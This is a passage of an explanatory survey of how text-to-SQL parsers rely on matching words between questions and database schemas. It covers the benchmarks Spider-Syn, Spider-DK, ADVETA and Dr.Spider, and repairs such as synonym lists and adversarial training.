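One example sentence is about the sprinter Gabriele Becker competing at the 1995 World Championships. The correct answers link "1995" to the column Year and "World Championships" to the column Competition. Neither column name appears in the sentence, so a model that only looked for repeated names would get this example wrong. Deng and colleagues produced such answers automatically by searching each sentence for the contents of the table's cells. Matching column names would often fail on the resulting training examples.

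This pretraining took less than four hours on four graphics processors. For the parser that could not search the data, it raised execution accuracy from 69.8 to 74.2 percent on Spider and from 52.4 to 60.3 percent on Spider-Realistic, which narrowed the gap between the two sets from 17.4 to 13.9 points. The parser that could search the data gained about 3 points on both sets, so its gap barely changed.

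Deng and colleagues also tested GRAPPA, a rival pretraining method that generates questions by inserting column names into templates. Compared with ordinary BERT, GRAPPA raised exact-match accuracy by 4.0 points on Spider but only 1.2 points on Spider-Realistic. Deng and colleagues' own method raised it by 2.8 points on Spider and 4.1 on Spider-Realistic. Training on questions that repeat column names thus helped mostly on test questions that also repeat them. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because GRAPPA also trained on questions from IMDB and GeoQuery.

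### Why training favours the shortcut

A neural network learns by correcting its errors, so an example it already handles correctly has little influence on further training, even if that example contains other useful clues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, after the gradient, which determines how training changes the network's weights. The paper considers a class in which every example has one telltale feature and only some have a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the network learns the rarer one more slowly because learning the common one has already removed most of the error.

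In a simple demonstration in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network used both the horizontal and vertical positions of points on a plane to separate two classes. After a slight shift of the points, horizontal position alone was enough to separate them, and the network used only that.

A toy calculation shows how this could affect a parser. The numbers are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 training questions, and for each one the parser must choose among four columns. In 900 questions, the correct column's name appears and no other column's name does. In the other 100, no column name appears. The error on a question is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the parser gives to the correct column. (Under the usual training method, this is also the strength of the push to raise that column's score.)

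At first the parser guesses, so p is 0.25 and the error is 0.75 on every question. It then learns to choose the column whose name appears in the question. This rule raises p to 0.99 where it applies, but the parser still guesses on the other questions.

| Training questions | Total error before the rule | Total error after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 900 that name the column | 675 | 9 |
| 100 that do not | 75 | 75 |
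| All 1,000 | 750 | 84 |

The rule removes 89 percent of the error. The 900 questions contain other clues to the right column, such as the rest of the sentence, but only 9 units of error remain in those questions from which to learn them. Almost all the remaining error that could teach a system what words mean comes from the other 100 questions.

The parser scores about 92.5 percent on new questions of the same kind, because it correctly answers the 90 percent with a match and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest. If someone rewords the questions so that no column name appears, it scores 25 percent. If the new wording contains the name of a wrong column, it scores zero.

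The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument. The 100 unmatched questions still provide as strong a training signal as they did at the start, so a parser could learn from them. If only 41 percent of the questions had a match, as Lee and colleagues found for Spider using a strict measure, about 60 percent of the original error would remain. The shortcut is most damaging if partial names and values also count as matches, as they did for RAT-SQL.

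Copying also has the advantage that the same rule works for every database, whereas a parser must learn synonyms more or less one at a time. Learning that "altitude" can refer to `elevation` does little to help it match "base" to `home_port`. The two studies of gradient starvation make this account plausible but don't prove it, because neither tested text-to-SQL parsers.

### Skewed questions or built-in matching?

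Parsers may depend on shared words for two reasons. The training questions may have repeated column names so often that any network trained on them would learn to copy the names. Engineers may also have built the dependence in by giving parsers such as RAT-SQL explicit labels for matching words. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different results if researchers change only the questions or only the labels.

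| Change | If skewed questions are to blame | If built-in matching is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the match labels but keep the training questions | The parser still fails on reworded questions | Most of the weakness disappears |
| Reword the training questions but keep the match labels | Most of the weakness disappears | The parser still fails when the labels vanish |

The parser that Suhr and colleagues tested had no match labels, yet it did poorly on the older datasets. This suggests that built-in matching does not fully explain the poor results, although those datasets differed from Spider in many other ways.

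Gan and colleagues made both changes to RAT-SQL with BERT. They trained it on either Spider's original questions or a version with synonyms in place of schema words, and with or without match labels. They measured exact-match accuracy on Spider's development set and on three altered versions of it. People chose the synonyms for the first altered version, in the same way as for the reworded training questions. Programs chose the substitutes for the other two, one using BERT and the other GloVe word vectors.

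| Training questions | Match labels | Spider | Synonyms chosen by people | Substitutes from BERT | Substitutes from GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | yes | 69.7 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 38.0 |
| original | no | 69.3 | 52.7 | 54.3 | 45.4 |
| reworded | yes | 68.1 | 58.0 | 55.7 | 47.7 |
| reworded | no | 69.7 | 60.4 | 58.8 | 51.0 |

On the synonyms chosen by people, removing the labels gained 4.5 points and rewording the training questions gained 9.8. The reworded training questions had an advantage because they resembled this test, so the gap probably overstates how much more the questions matter than the labels. The gains were much closer on the substitutes from BERT, at 5.5 points for removing the labels and 6.9 for rewording the questions. On the substitutes from GloVe, the gains were 7.4 and 9.7.

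The evidence therefore supports both explanations, though it supports skewed questions somewhat more. The two changes together worked better than either alone on all three altered sets, without reducing accuracy on the original questions. Even with both changes, accuracy was 9.3 points lower on the synonyms chosen by people than on Spider. BERT can still match words without the labels, and replacing words with synonyms leaves the rest of each training question as explicit as before.

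## Replacing words with synonyms and the first repairs, 2021

Spider-Realistic removed column names from 508 questions. A larger test, Spider-Syn, replaced both table and column names with synonyms, and covered Spider's training questions too. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, built it to imitate users who have never seen the schema and use their own words for its contents. They also tried to repair the parsers that failed on it, either by giving them lists of synonyms or by training them on reworded questions.

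### How four students chose the synonyms

Four graduate students in computer science rewrote the questions by hand. They worked on one subject at a time, since synonyms depend on the database. "Flight number" can become "flight code" in a database about aviation, though "number" and "code" are not synonyms in general. "Country" can often replace "nationality", but the students avoided it where "country" meant a person's country of birth.

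They changed only words that referred to tables, columns or stored values, and mostly chose common replacements. Some replacements were phrases, as when "population" became "number of residents". They never replaced "id", "age", "name" or "year", which they treated as the standard words for those things. They could also consult the data when choosing a replacement. For example, a column called `location` contained only city names, so they wrote "city", as someone who didn't know the schema probably would.

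The students then reviewed one another's choices, and native English speakers reviewed them again. To save time, the students worked from lists of substitutions without rereading every question. In the list for a database about countries, for example, "country" became "nation" 35 times. Reviewers can quickly spot a bad synonym in such a list, but they can't tell whether a good one fits a particular sentence. In the same list, "greatest percentage of" became "most", which can also mean more than half.

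The students changed 5,672 of the 8,034 questions, including 873 of the 1,034 in the development set. The gold queries stayed the same.

### Wrong columns, right keywords

Gan and colleagues tested parsers that had trained only on Spider's original questions. The scores are exact-match accuracy on the development set, in percent.

| Parser | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
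| GNN | 48.5 | 23.6 | 24.9 |
| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 | 21.5 |

These averages include the 161 questions that the students left unchanged. On the changed questions, the drop works out to about 34 points for RAT-SQL and 25 for RAT-SQL with BERT, even though nobody had chosen the synonyms to fool a parser.

The researchers scored each part of the queries separately to find where the errors were. The figures below are F1 scores out of 100 for RAT-SQL with BERT.

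| Part of the query | Spider | Spider-Syn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns to return (SELECT) | 91.0 | 69.9 | −21.1 |
| The same, ignoring functions such as AVG | 92.6 | 71.2 | −21.4 |
| Grouping (GROUP BY) | 81.6 | 55.3 | −26.3 |
| Sorting (ORDER BY) | 83.1 | 76.8 | −6.3 |
| Row filters (WHERE) | 77.2 | 71.5 | −5.7 |
| SQL keywords | 89.7 | 87.6 | −2.1 |
| Use of AND and OR | 97.9 | 97.7 | −0.2 |

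The keyword score, which ignores column names, barely changed, so the parser could usually still identify when a question called for grouping or sorting. But it then grouped by the wrong column or returned the wrong one. The SELECT score falls just as much when functions are left out of it, which also suggests that the errors are in the columns.

Scores for filters and sorting fell less. Nearly all the values in the questions were unchanged, and a value can identify the column to filter. The protected words may have helped with sorting, since age and year are natural things to sort by. Sorting scores had fallen much further on Spider-Realistic, which left out the names of the sorting columns.

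### Changing the names that the parser sees

One of the two repairs leaves the parser as it is and changes its input. Gan and colleagues call it *multi-annotation selection*, and it has three steps:

1. Someone prepares a list of other names for each table and column. The list for a table called `country` might contain "nation" and "state".
2. When a question arrives, the system checks whether it contains any of the listed names.
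3. If it does, the parser receives that name in place of the schema's own. If not, it receives the original name.

In the ferry database, the list for `home_port` might include "base". For the question "Which ferries have Oban as their base?", the parser would receive a column labelled "base", and its word matching would work again. The substitute is only a label, so the finished query still uses `home_port`.

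This needs no retraining, and an administrator can add a word at any time. But somebody has to supply the words, much as engineers did for their word lists in the 1970s. Gan and colleagues tried hand-made lists, which contained the synonyms used in Spider-Syn itself, and automatic lists, which contained the words whose GloVe vectors were nearest to each name's. The automatic lists offered many more alternatives.

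### Training on generated questions

The other repair was *adversarial training*, which means training a network on inputs designed to make it fail. In each round, a program altered some of Spider's questions, and the parser trained on both the originals and the altered copies.

The program was BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest words that could replace a given word. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), the paper that introduced it, explains that the program leaves the original word in place because BERT's suggestions then tend to be closer to that word's meaning. If the program hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog".

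Even so, a single question may not make a word's meaning clear. In one example, BERT-Attack treated "head" as a body part when it meant the head of a department. Gan and colleagues therefore gave BERT-Attack several other questions on the same subject along with the one it was altering. They also let it replace only words for schema items and values, and kept it from replacing the same four words that were protected in Spider-Syn.

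For comparison, they trained one parser on questions in which they replaced each chosen word with a GloVe neighbour, without considering the rest of the sentence. They trained another on Spider-Syn's training questions. All the parsers below are RAT-SQL with BERT, and the scores are exact-match accuracy in percent.

| Repair | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 48.2 |
| Hand-made synonym lists | 67.4 | 62.6 |
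| Automatic synonym lists | 68.7 | 56.0 |
| Training on Spider-Syn questions | 67.8 | 59.9 |
| Training on questions altered with BERT | 68.7 | 58.5 |
| Training on questions altered with word vectors | 48.7 | 27.7 |

All but the last repair gained between 8 and 14 points on Spider-Syn and lost 1 or 2 on the original questions. The questions altered with BERT were nearly as useful for training as those written by people, even though the human-written ones had an advantage. In the development set, 35 percent of the changes were to words and phrases that the students had also replaced in the training set.

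### Why training on word vectors failed

GloVe gives each word a single vector, and words with opposite meanings often get similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive", and "west" among those of "east". They corrected this by moving known synonyms closer together and known opposites further apart. But each word still has only one vector afterwards, so its neighbours are the same whichever sense a sentence uses.

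For example, this turned the training question "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" into "Which trajectory are taught on jour MTW?" A trajectory is a course in another sense, and "jour" is French for "day". Gan and colleagues compared BERT's vectors and found that the schema item closest to "trajectory" was "grade conversion", not "courses". The training data therefore penalised the parser for choosing the closest item, while other altered questions, such as one that replaced "phone" with "telephones", rewarded the same choice. Gan and colleagues suggest that these contradictory examples kept the parser from learning.

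They offer this only as a conjecture, but two results support it. The parser lost 21 points on Spider's original questions, so the training had damaged more than its handling of synonyms. It also scored 29.7 percent on test questions altered with word vectors, below the unrepaired parser's 38.0 percent, even though practice with the new words should have helped if they had merely been unfamiliar.

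Word vectors did not cause this harm in the automatic lists, which raised accuracy from 48.2 to 56.0 percent. A wrong entry in a list matters only if a question contains it, and few people would type "trajectory" when asking about courses. During training, however, the parser learns from every wrong substitute.

### What the synonym lists prove

Gan and colleagues conclude from the success of the hand-made lists that parsers fail on Spider-Syn largely because they rely on matching words. The evidence is good, because the lists changed only the names that the parser saw, yet they recovered 14.4 of the 21.5 points that RAT-SQL with BERT had lost, or 67 percent. They also recovered 59 percent of GNN's loss and 44 percent of IRNet's. If the parsers had mainly failed to work out query structure, changing the names would have made little difference.

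In their 2023 study of schema linking, Gan and colleagues repeated the test on a version of RAT-SQL with BERT but without match labels. The hand-made lists raised its accuracy on Spider-Syn by only 6.2 points, from 52.7 to 58.9 percent. Much of the original gain therefore came from restoring the labels. The remaining gain shows that BERT also benefits when the question and the schema use the same word.

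The lists are much less convincing as a fix because they contained the test's own synonyms, which the researchers acknowledge is an ideal case. A fairer test uses synonyms from another source, as in the two question sets that Gan and colleagues built by attacking RAT-SQL with BERT, where programs chose the substitutes. The instructions published with the code for *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* describe how such an attack can run in several rounds, each new round altering the questions that the parser still answered correctly.

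The table gives exact-match accuracy on both sets. An asterisk means that the repair and the test took their synonyms from the same source.

| Repair | Substitutes from word vectors | Substitutes from BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 48.8 |
| Hand-made synonym lists | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| Automatic synonym lists | 61.2* | 52.5 |
| Training on Spider-Syn questions | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Training on questions altered with BERT | 55.7 | 59.2* |
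| Training on questions altered with word vectors | 29.7* | 33.8 |

The parser did worse with the hand-made lists than with no repair. GNN and IRNet also lost about 2 or 3 points on both sets. A list that lacks the right synonym should leave the parser's score unchanged, so the lists themselves must have done some harm.

The likely cause is false matches. If the list for `home_port` includes "base" and someone asks for the base fare on the Oban route, the system would relabel `home_port` as "base" and create a perfect match with the wrong column. This would also explain why the hand-made lists lowered the score by 2.3 points on Spider's original questions. In the 2023 study, the parser without match labels lost only 0.7 points there and less than 2 on each of the other two sets, which fits this explanation because a false match should do less damage when no label marks it.

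Gan and colleagues considered synonym lists more effective than adversarial training, but the lists' best scores, 62.6 and 61.2 percent, both come from tests that shared synonyms with the lists. If those two results are excluded, training on questions altered with BERT looks better. It beat the automatic lists on Spider-Syn by 2.5 points and raised accuracy on the word-vector substitutes by almost 18 points. Some of that last gain may be luck, because the attack targeted one network and retraining produces a different one. The two repairs also worked well together. The parser trained on BERT's substitutes and given automatic lists scored 59.6 percent on Spider-Syn, 62.4 percent on the word-vector set and 58.0 percent on the BERT set.

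### Finding links without a list

Any list will miss some words. The following year, researchers tried to get the links from a pretrained language model instead, since it has already seen most synonyms in ordinary text. The parser of Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Enhanced Text-to-SQL Parsing via Iteratively Learning Schema Linking Graph*, first gives the model the question and the schema together. It then hides one word of the question at a time and measures how far the vector of each table or column moves:

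f(q_i, s_j) = d(s_j without q_i, s_j)

Here q_i is the hidden word, s_j is the vector of a schema item, and d is the ordinary distance between two vectors. If hiding "base" moves the vector of `home_port` far, the model has apparently connected the two, and the parser records a link. It discards links below a set threshold and adjusts the rest as it trains on SQL.

*Proton* (2022) used a similar method. In one of its examples, "category" replaces "type" in a question about pets. LGESQL, a leading parser that compared strings, missed the column `PetType`, while Proton found it. Both methods still depend on which words the model treats as related, and *BERT-ATTACK* notes that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

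### Substitutes that are not synonyms

Some of Spider-Syn's replacements change the meaning of the question. "How many dog pets are raised by female students?" became "How many puppy pets are raised by female students?", but the gold query still counts every dog. Gan and colleagues justify this by noting that the database lists dogs and cats but no puppies, so "dog" is the only value the user could mean. They promise only that the gold query remains suitable, not that the two questions mean exactly the same thing.

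That is a reasonable guess about a careless user, but someone who really wants to know about puppies would get the wrong number. A cautious system might prompt the user to clarify. The effect on the scores is tiny. The students changed words for stored values in only 27 questions, and exact match ignores values, so a query for "puppy" would still count as correct.

The questions altered by programs have a bigger problem, which is that the new word can change the meaning. BERT-Attack changed a question about customers "with a mailshot" into one about customers "with a mailbox". If a parser fails on this question, that doesn't necessarily mean it failed to understand a synonym.

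Studies of similar attacks on text classifiers suggest that such cases are common. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers 100 substitutions in context from each of four attack programs. When the workers rated whether each substitution preserved the meaning, only 7 percent of BERT-Attack's substitutions scored above "somewhat agree". The best program, which used corrected word vectors, reached 24 percent. Since an attack usually changes several words, the researchers estimate that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks altered the meaning.

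Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the words that such programs choose from. Of 30 candidates to replace a word in a news story, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense when the candidates came from corrected word vectors, and 0.14 when they came from BERT and its input included the original word. This count is too strict because it includes only synonyms listed in WordNet. "Flight code", for example, would probably not count, although it works well in an aviation database.

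Gan and colleagues restricted their programs more than most attackers do, so these percentages don't apply directly. But an attack that keeps trying substitutes until the parser fails will tend to favour ones that change the meaning, so the drops of 31.7 and 20.9 points on the two attacked sets probably exaggerate how badly the parser handles real synonyms. The drop of 21.5 points on Spider-Syn is better evidence, because people chose those words without trying to cause errors.

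### Spider-DK: questions that need outside knowledge

Yu and colleagues had tried to keep Spider free of questions that need outside knowledge, but some got in. In *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) identified five kinds of outside knowledge in the training questions and built a test around them called Spider-DK, for "domain knowledge".

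They took 535 examples from Spider's development set and altered 265 of them to require such knowledge, leaving the other 270 unchanged. Sometimes they altered the gold query as well. For example, they changed "Compute the average age of dogs" to ask about abandoned dogs and added the condition `abandoned_y = 1` to the query.

They avoided requiring knowledge that nobody could be expected to have. For example, GeoQuery, an older dataset, includes the question "how many major cities are there?", where a major city means one with more than 150,000 people. When they gave this question to five computer science graduate students, none wrote the right query.

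The table lists the five kinds of knowledge, with examples from Spider's training set. The last two columns give percentages: each kind's share of the altered questions, and the exact-match accuracy of RAT-SQL with BERT on questions of that kind.

| Knowledge needed | Words in the question | Part of the gold query | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word stands for two columns | "the name of the teacher" | `SELECT firstname, lastname` | 28.7 | 3.9 |
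| A simple inference | "date of birth from old to young" | `ORDER BY date_of_birth ASC` | 24.5 | 12.3 |
| A synonym for a stored value | "in the US" | `billing_country = "USA"` | 27.5 | 41.1 |
| A word that implies a condition | "got accepted" | `decision = "yes"` | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| A word that usually means something else | "max speed higher than 1000" | `max_speed > 1000` | 12.5 | 30.3 |

The accuracy of RAT-SQL with BERT on all 535 examples fell from 73.3 percent to 40.9 percent after the changes. It scored 19.6 percent on the 265 altered examples, though the published totals imply that it had answered about 85 percent of them correctly in their original form. Some of that fall is due to added conditions, which make the queries harder regardless of wording. The fourth kind has only 22 examples, so its score of 4.5 percent represents one correct answer.

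The parser scored 92.0 percent on 125 training questions that required these same kinds of knowledge. It had learned to answer those questions without learning knowledge that it could use elsewhere. Replacing BERT with GAP, a newer pretrained model, raised accuracy on Spider-DK only to 44.1 percent. *LEAF-SQL* (2026) still found that GPT-4o, a large language model, scored lower on Spider-DK and Spider-Syn than on Spider.

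In Spider's training questions, for example, "from old to young" appears more often with ages than with dates of birth. Ages have to be sorted from high to low, so the parser learned to sort in descending order. It did the same in the question about dates of birth, which put the youngest person first.

Only the synonyms for stored values resemble Spider-Syn's questions. IRNet did about as well on them as RAT-SQL with BERT, at 42.4 percent, because it looks values up in ConceptNet. Even these scores overstate accuracy, since a query that looks for "US" in a column containing only "USA" would count as correct but return nothing.

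In the other questions, unlike in synonym tests, word matching often works. The question about dates of birth gives the column's exact name, but the parser sorts in the wrong direction. In the question about speed, "max" is part of the column name `max_speed`, but parsers have also learned to treat it as a request for the function MAX, so they may use it twice and write `max(max_speed)`. A longer list of synonyms would not correct either mistake.

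## Renamed columns and implied references, 2021 to 2023

Spider-Syn changed words in the questions but left the databases unchanged. In working databases, administrators often rename or add columns while users keep asking the same questions. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* (Pi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested parsers on both kinds of database change with a benchmark called ADVETA. A year later, Dr.Spider altered databases, questions and queries in separate tests, so researchers could compare how parsers performed when a question omitted a column's name and when only its word order changed.

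### New names and confusable neighbours

ADVETA alters the tables of Spider, WikiSQL and WTQ (a set of questions about Wikipedia tables). Pi and colleagues wanted changes that might mislead a parser but still let a human expert write the correct query.

A new name had to mean the same as the old one in its table and sound natural to a native speaker. In a table of students, "height" can become "tallness" but not "altitude". "Racer-up" can't replace "runner-up", even though a runner is a racer. Some replacements are less literal, such as "Tel." for "Cell number".

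An added column had to be closely related to an existing one without meaning the same thing, as profits are related to sales. In one example, a table of students' names and scores gains a column for the instructor's name and another for a grade. The gold query stays the same. The grade column comes close to breaking the rule, since someone who asks about a student's score might accept either the score or the grade.

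Five hired annotators spent 253 hours on the work. They could search the web for new names, but they picked the added columns from 20 that a program suggested. In each test run, every column in the gold query got a randomly chosen new name or a new column alongside it. The figures below are exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Parser | Benchmark | Original tables | Columns renamed | Columns added |
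|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRAT | Spider | 69.9 | 23.8 | 36.4 |
| ETA | Spider | 70.8 | 27.6 | 39.9 |
| SQLova | WikiSQL | 81.6 | 27.2 | 66.2 |
| CESQL | WikiSQL | 84.3 | 52.2 | 71.2 |
| SQUALL | WTQ | 44.1 | 22.8 | 32.9 |

Pi and colleagues also tested two parsers on two sets of multi-turn questions that use Spider's tables. Across all nine tests, they report average relative drops of 53.1 percent for renamed columns and 25.6 percent for added ones, or about 32 and 16 percentage points.

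Renaming the columns hurt ETA far more than rewording the questions did. It lost 43 points on the renamed columns and 20 on Spider-Syn, where it scored 50.6 percent. Much of the difference is probably due to how much each test changed. Spider-Syn left some questions alone and kept common words such as "name" and "year", while ADVETA renamed every column that a query needed. If a parser recognises each renamed column 70 percent of the time, it will get a query with three of them right only 0.7³, or 34 percent, of the time. Chang and colleagues later reused ADVETA's names for Dr.Spider but replaced only some columns at a time. RAT-SQL, a close relative of DuoRAT, lost 22 points of exact-match accuracy on that test, compared with DuoRAT's loss of 46 on ADVETA.

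The harm from added columns is harder to explain, because the question still shares as many words with the right column as before. According to Chang and colleagues, Ma and Wang found in 2021 that changing parts of a database that a question doesn't mention lowered parsers' scores by only 2.5 points on average. The columns added in ADVETA did more harm because the annotators chose them as plausible alternatives to the right one. When a table has both a student name and an instructor name, the word "name" in a question is no longer enough to identify the right column.

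To find out how much of the loss came from schema linking, Pi and colleagues gave ETA the human-corrected links that Lei and colleagues had made for Spider, updated for the new names.

| Links | Original tables | Columns renamed | Columns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA's own | 70.8 | 27.6 | 39.9 |
| Human-corrected | 75.2 | 55.7 | 71.3 |

With correct links, the added columns lowered the score by only 4 points, so nearly all the harm they did came from confusion over which column the words meant. The renamed columns still lowered it by 19.5 points. Pi and colleagues found that in the failures, ETA kept writing columns and tables whose names resembled the question, even where the links pointed elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the parser depends on shared words, because it already had the right column in its input.

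ETA itself missed column links more often than it made wrong ones. On the renamed tables, 85 percent of the links it made were correct, but it made only 37 percent of those it should have made.

### Training on altered tables

Pi and colleagues then tried to repair the parsers by training them on altered tables. Programs such as BERT-Attack rewrite a sentence one word at a time, which suits column names poorly: a column name has no sentence around it, and no single-word swap turns "written by" into "author". The researchers' own method, *contextualized table augmentation*, uses the rest of the table as context. For each column in a training table, it works as follows:

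1. Search 600,000 tables from the web for the 100 most similar to the training table.
2. From the columns of those tables, keep the 20 whose names have the closest word vectors to the target column's name.
3. Make more candidates by replacing words in the column's name with synonyms from the Oxford Dictionary.
4. Sort the candidates into new names and new columns with a language model that judges whether one statement implies another.

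The last step deals with a weakness of word vectors, which place "sales" and "profits" close together. The model compares phrases such as "Company sales" and "Company profits" in both directions and gives each direction a score, e₁ and e₂, between 0 and 1. The sorting rule is:

- new name if min(e₁, e₂) ≥ 0.65
- new column if max(e₁, e₂) ≤ 0.45

A new name must score high in both directions, since a one-way implication may only mean that one term is broader than the other. In trials, "runner-up" to "second place" scored 0.97, and "company sales" to "company profits" scored 0.02. For `home_port` in the ferry database, the rule should ideally accept "base" as a new name and "last port of call" as a new column.

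During training, each question appears with three versions of its table: the original, one with renamed columns and one with added columns. The table below compares this method with simpler ways of choosing the words. The parser is ETA for Spider and SQLova for WikiSQL. Scores are again exact-match accuracy in percent.

| Source of altered tables | Spider, original | Spider, renamed | Spider, added | WikiSQL, original | WikiSQL, renamed | WikiSQL, added |
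|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 27.6 | 39.9 | 81.6 | 27.2 | 66.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 68.1 | 26.9 | 43.1 | 80.1 | 56.8 | 77.9 |
| Word vectors | 68.3 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 80.8 | 60.7 | 78.2 |
| Full method | 69.8 | 35.8 | 50.6 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Full method without step 4 | 69.6 | 29.8 | 47.8 | 80.6 | 61.3 | 78.6 |

The full method outperformed the others on every altered set. Without step 4, it lost most of its gain on Spider's renamed columns. The simpler methods often produced bad names, such as "guy" for a column called "type", and a parser trained on such pairs learns false synonyms.

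The repair recovered 77 percent of what the parser had lost to renaming on WikiSQL, but only 19 percent on Spider. Pi and colleagues attribute the gap to topic overlap, which is much greater between WikiSQL's training and test tables than between Spider's. If they are right, the training mostly taught the parsers particular alternative names, which helps little when a database on a new subject needs different ones.

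The gains on added columns may be somewhat inflated, because the program that suggested columns to the annotators used the same search as steps 1 and 2 of the training method. Pi and colleagues consider the risk negligible, given the number of web tables and the separation of Spider's training and test databases. But when they removed the search from the training method, ETA's score on Spider fell by 7.6 points on added columns and only 1.1 on renamed ones, which is consistent with inflation from the shared search. The scores on renamed columns avoid this problem because the annotators chose the new names without the program.

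Training on altered tables also helped with reworded questions. It raised ETA's score on Spider-Syn from 50.6 to 60.4 percent, recovering about half of the points lost to synonyms. But the hand-made synonym lists from the Spider-Syn study did not help with Spider's renamed columns. Accuracy with them was 27.3 percent, no better than with no repair.

### Seventeen changes in Dr.Spider

ADVETA and Spider-Syn each tested one or two kinds of change. Chang and colleagues applied 17 kinds to Spider's development set to build Dr.Spider, which contains about 15,000 pairs of original and altered examples. Three of the 17 affect the database, nine affect the question, and five affect the query.

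The database changes replace column names with synonyms or abbreviations (`ranking_points` becomes `rank_pts`), or change how the same information is stored, such as using a birth year instead of an age. The query changes, which require a different query, alter the type of comparison, the sort direction, the number of results, a text value or a numerical value.

The paraphrased questions took the most work. Crowdworkers had written 500 paraphrases, of which 270 kept the original meaning, and Chang and colleagues sorted those 270 into nine kinds. They gave five examples of each kind to OPT, a language model with 66 billion parameters, and had it write and explain 20 paraphrases of each new question. They used a second model to remove paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, and a set of rules to remove those of the wrong kind.

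Three people with SQL expertise reviewed the paraphrases that passed the filters and accepted 63 percent. They rejected, for example, "Which songs have titles and singers?" as a paraphrase of "What are the song titles and singer names?" Chang and colleagues compare the 63 percent favourably with the 54 percent of human paraphrases that were usable, but the filters had already removed many of the model's bad ones. Most paraphrases had only one reviewer. On the 5 percent that all three read, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some faulty paraphrases therefore probably remain, which would exaggerate the drops in accuracy.

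For each change, Dr.Spider reports accuracy before it, accuracy after it and relative robustness accuracy. If B is the set of questions answered correctly before the change and A the set answered correctly after it,

relative robustness accuracy = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose two parsers each answer ten questions about the ferries, and then an administrator renames `home_port`.

| | Parser 1 | Parser 2 |
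|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 8 | 5 |
| Correct after | 6 | 4 |
| Correct both times | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy before | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy after | 60% | 40% |
| Relative robustness accuracy | 5/8 = 62.5% | 4/5 = 80% |

After the change, parser 1 is still more useful, but parser 2 is more consistent. Overall accuracy can also stay the same even when a change affects which questions a parser answers correctly. On 178 questions with an altered comparison, Picard scored 68.0 percent both before and after, yet its relative robustness accuracy was 89.3 percent. It must have lost about 13 of the questions it had answered correctly and gained about 13 others.

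### Picard on reworded questions

Picard was the most accurate parser that Chang and colleagues trained or obtained for the study. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) describe it in *PICARD* as a checking procedure added to T5, a pretrained language model that turns one text into another. They first trained a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters on Spider. The model writes a query piece by piece, and at each step Picard rejects any likely continuation that can't lead to valid SQL for the database.

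Models that turn questions into queries can rely heavily on the question's words. Asked for the "cell phone" of each professional, a smaller T5 model used a nonexistent column called `cell_phone` instead of the real one, `cell_number`. Picard prevents invented names like this one, and it cut the share of unusable queries from 12 to 2 percent. It can't prevent a model from using the wrong column when that column exists.

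Picard's execution accuracy fell from 76.6 to 65.9 percent on average across all 17 changes. That is a loss of 10.7 percentage points, which Chang and colleagues report as a relative drop of 14.0 percent. Each change counts equally in the average, although some have over 2,000 examples and others fewer than 200.

The table gives Picard's results on the nine kinds of paraphrase, in percent.

| What changes in the question | Example | Before | After | Relative robustness |
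|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue for an SQL keyword, by synonym | "highest number of flights" becomes "most flights" | 72.6 | 66.3 | 88.0 |
| Cue for an SQL keyword, by phrasing | "the number of singers" becomes "how many singers" | 85.0 | 82.7 | 96.2 |
| Column, by synonym | "whose hometown is not" becomes "who were not born in" | 71.0 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Column, implied by phrasing | "the name of teachers" becomes "which teachers" | 86.9 | 64.9 | 73.0 |
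| Column, implied by an attribute | "the greatest number of year" becomes "the longest" | 58.8 | 56.3 | 82.9 |
| Column, implied by a value | "own cats as pets" becomes "own cats" | 82.9 | 69.4 | 81.7 |
| Value, by synonym | "USA" becomes "US" | 72.5 | 53.0 | 69.2 |
| Several of these | "students who are older than 20" becomes "students over 20" | 74.4 | 57.1 | 72.8 |
| Sentence structure only | "the name and nation of the singer who…" becomes "Which singers…? List their name and nation" | 79.6 | 78.3 | 96.1 |

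Chang and colleagues included the last kind of paraphrase as a control. It can rearrange the whole sentence but keeps the words that point to columns, values and SQL keywords. Picard lost only 1.3 points on these paraphrases, but 22.0 points on those that only implied a column, even though "which teachers" is as plain to a person as "the name of teachers". A parser that was generally bad at unfamiliar sentences would have done poorly on both. The contrast fits the word-matching explanation well, since Picard could handle a new sentence as long as the important words were still in it.

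In one error, Picard returned `winner_age` instead of `winner_name` when a paraphrase of the question about the three youngest winners asked "who" rather than mentioning names. The question involved age, but nothing in the new wording matched the name column.

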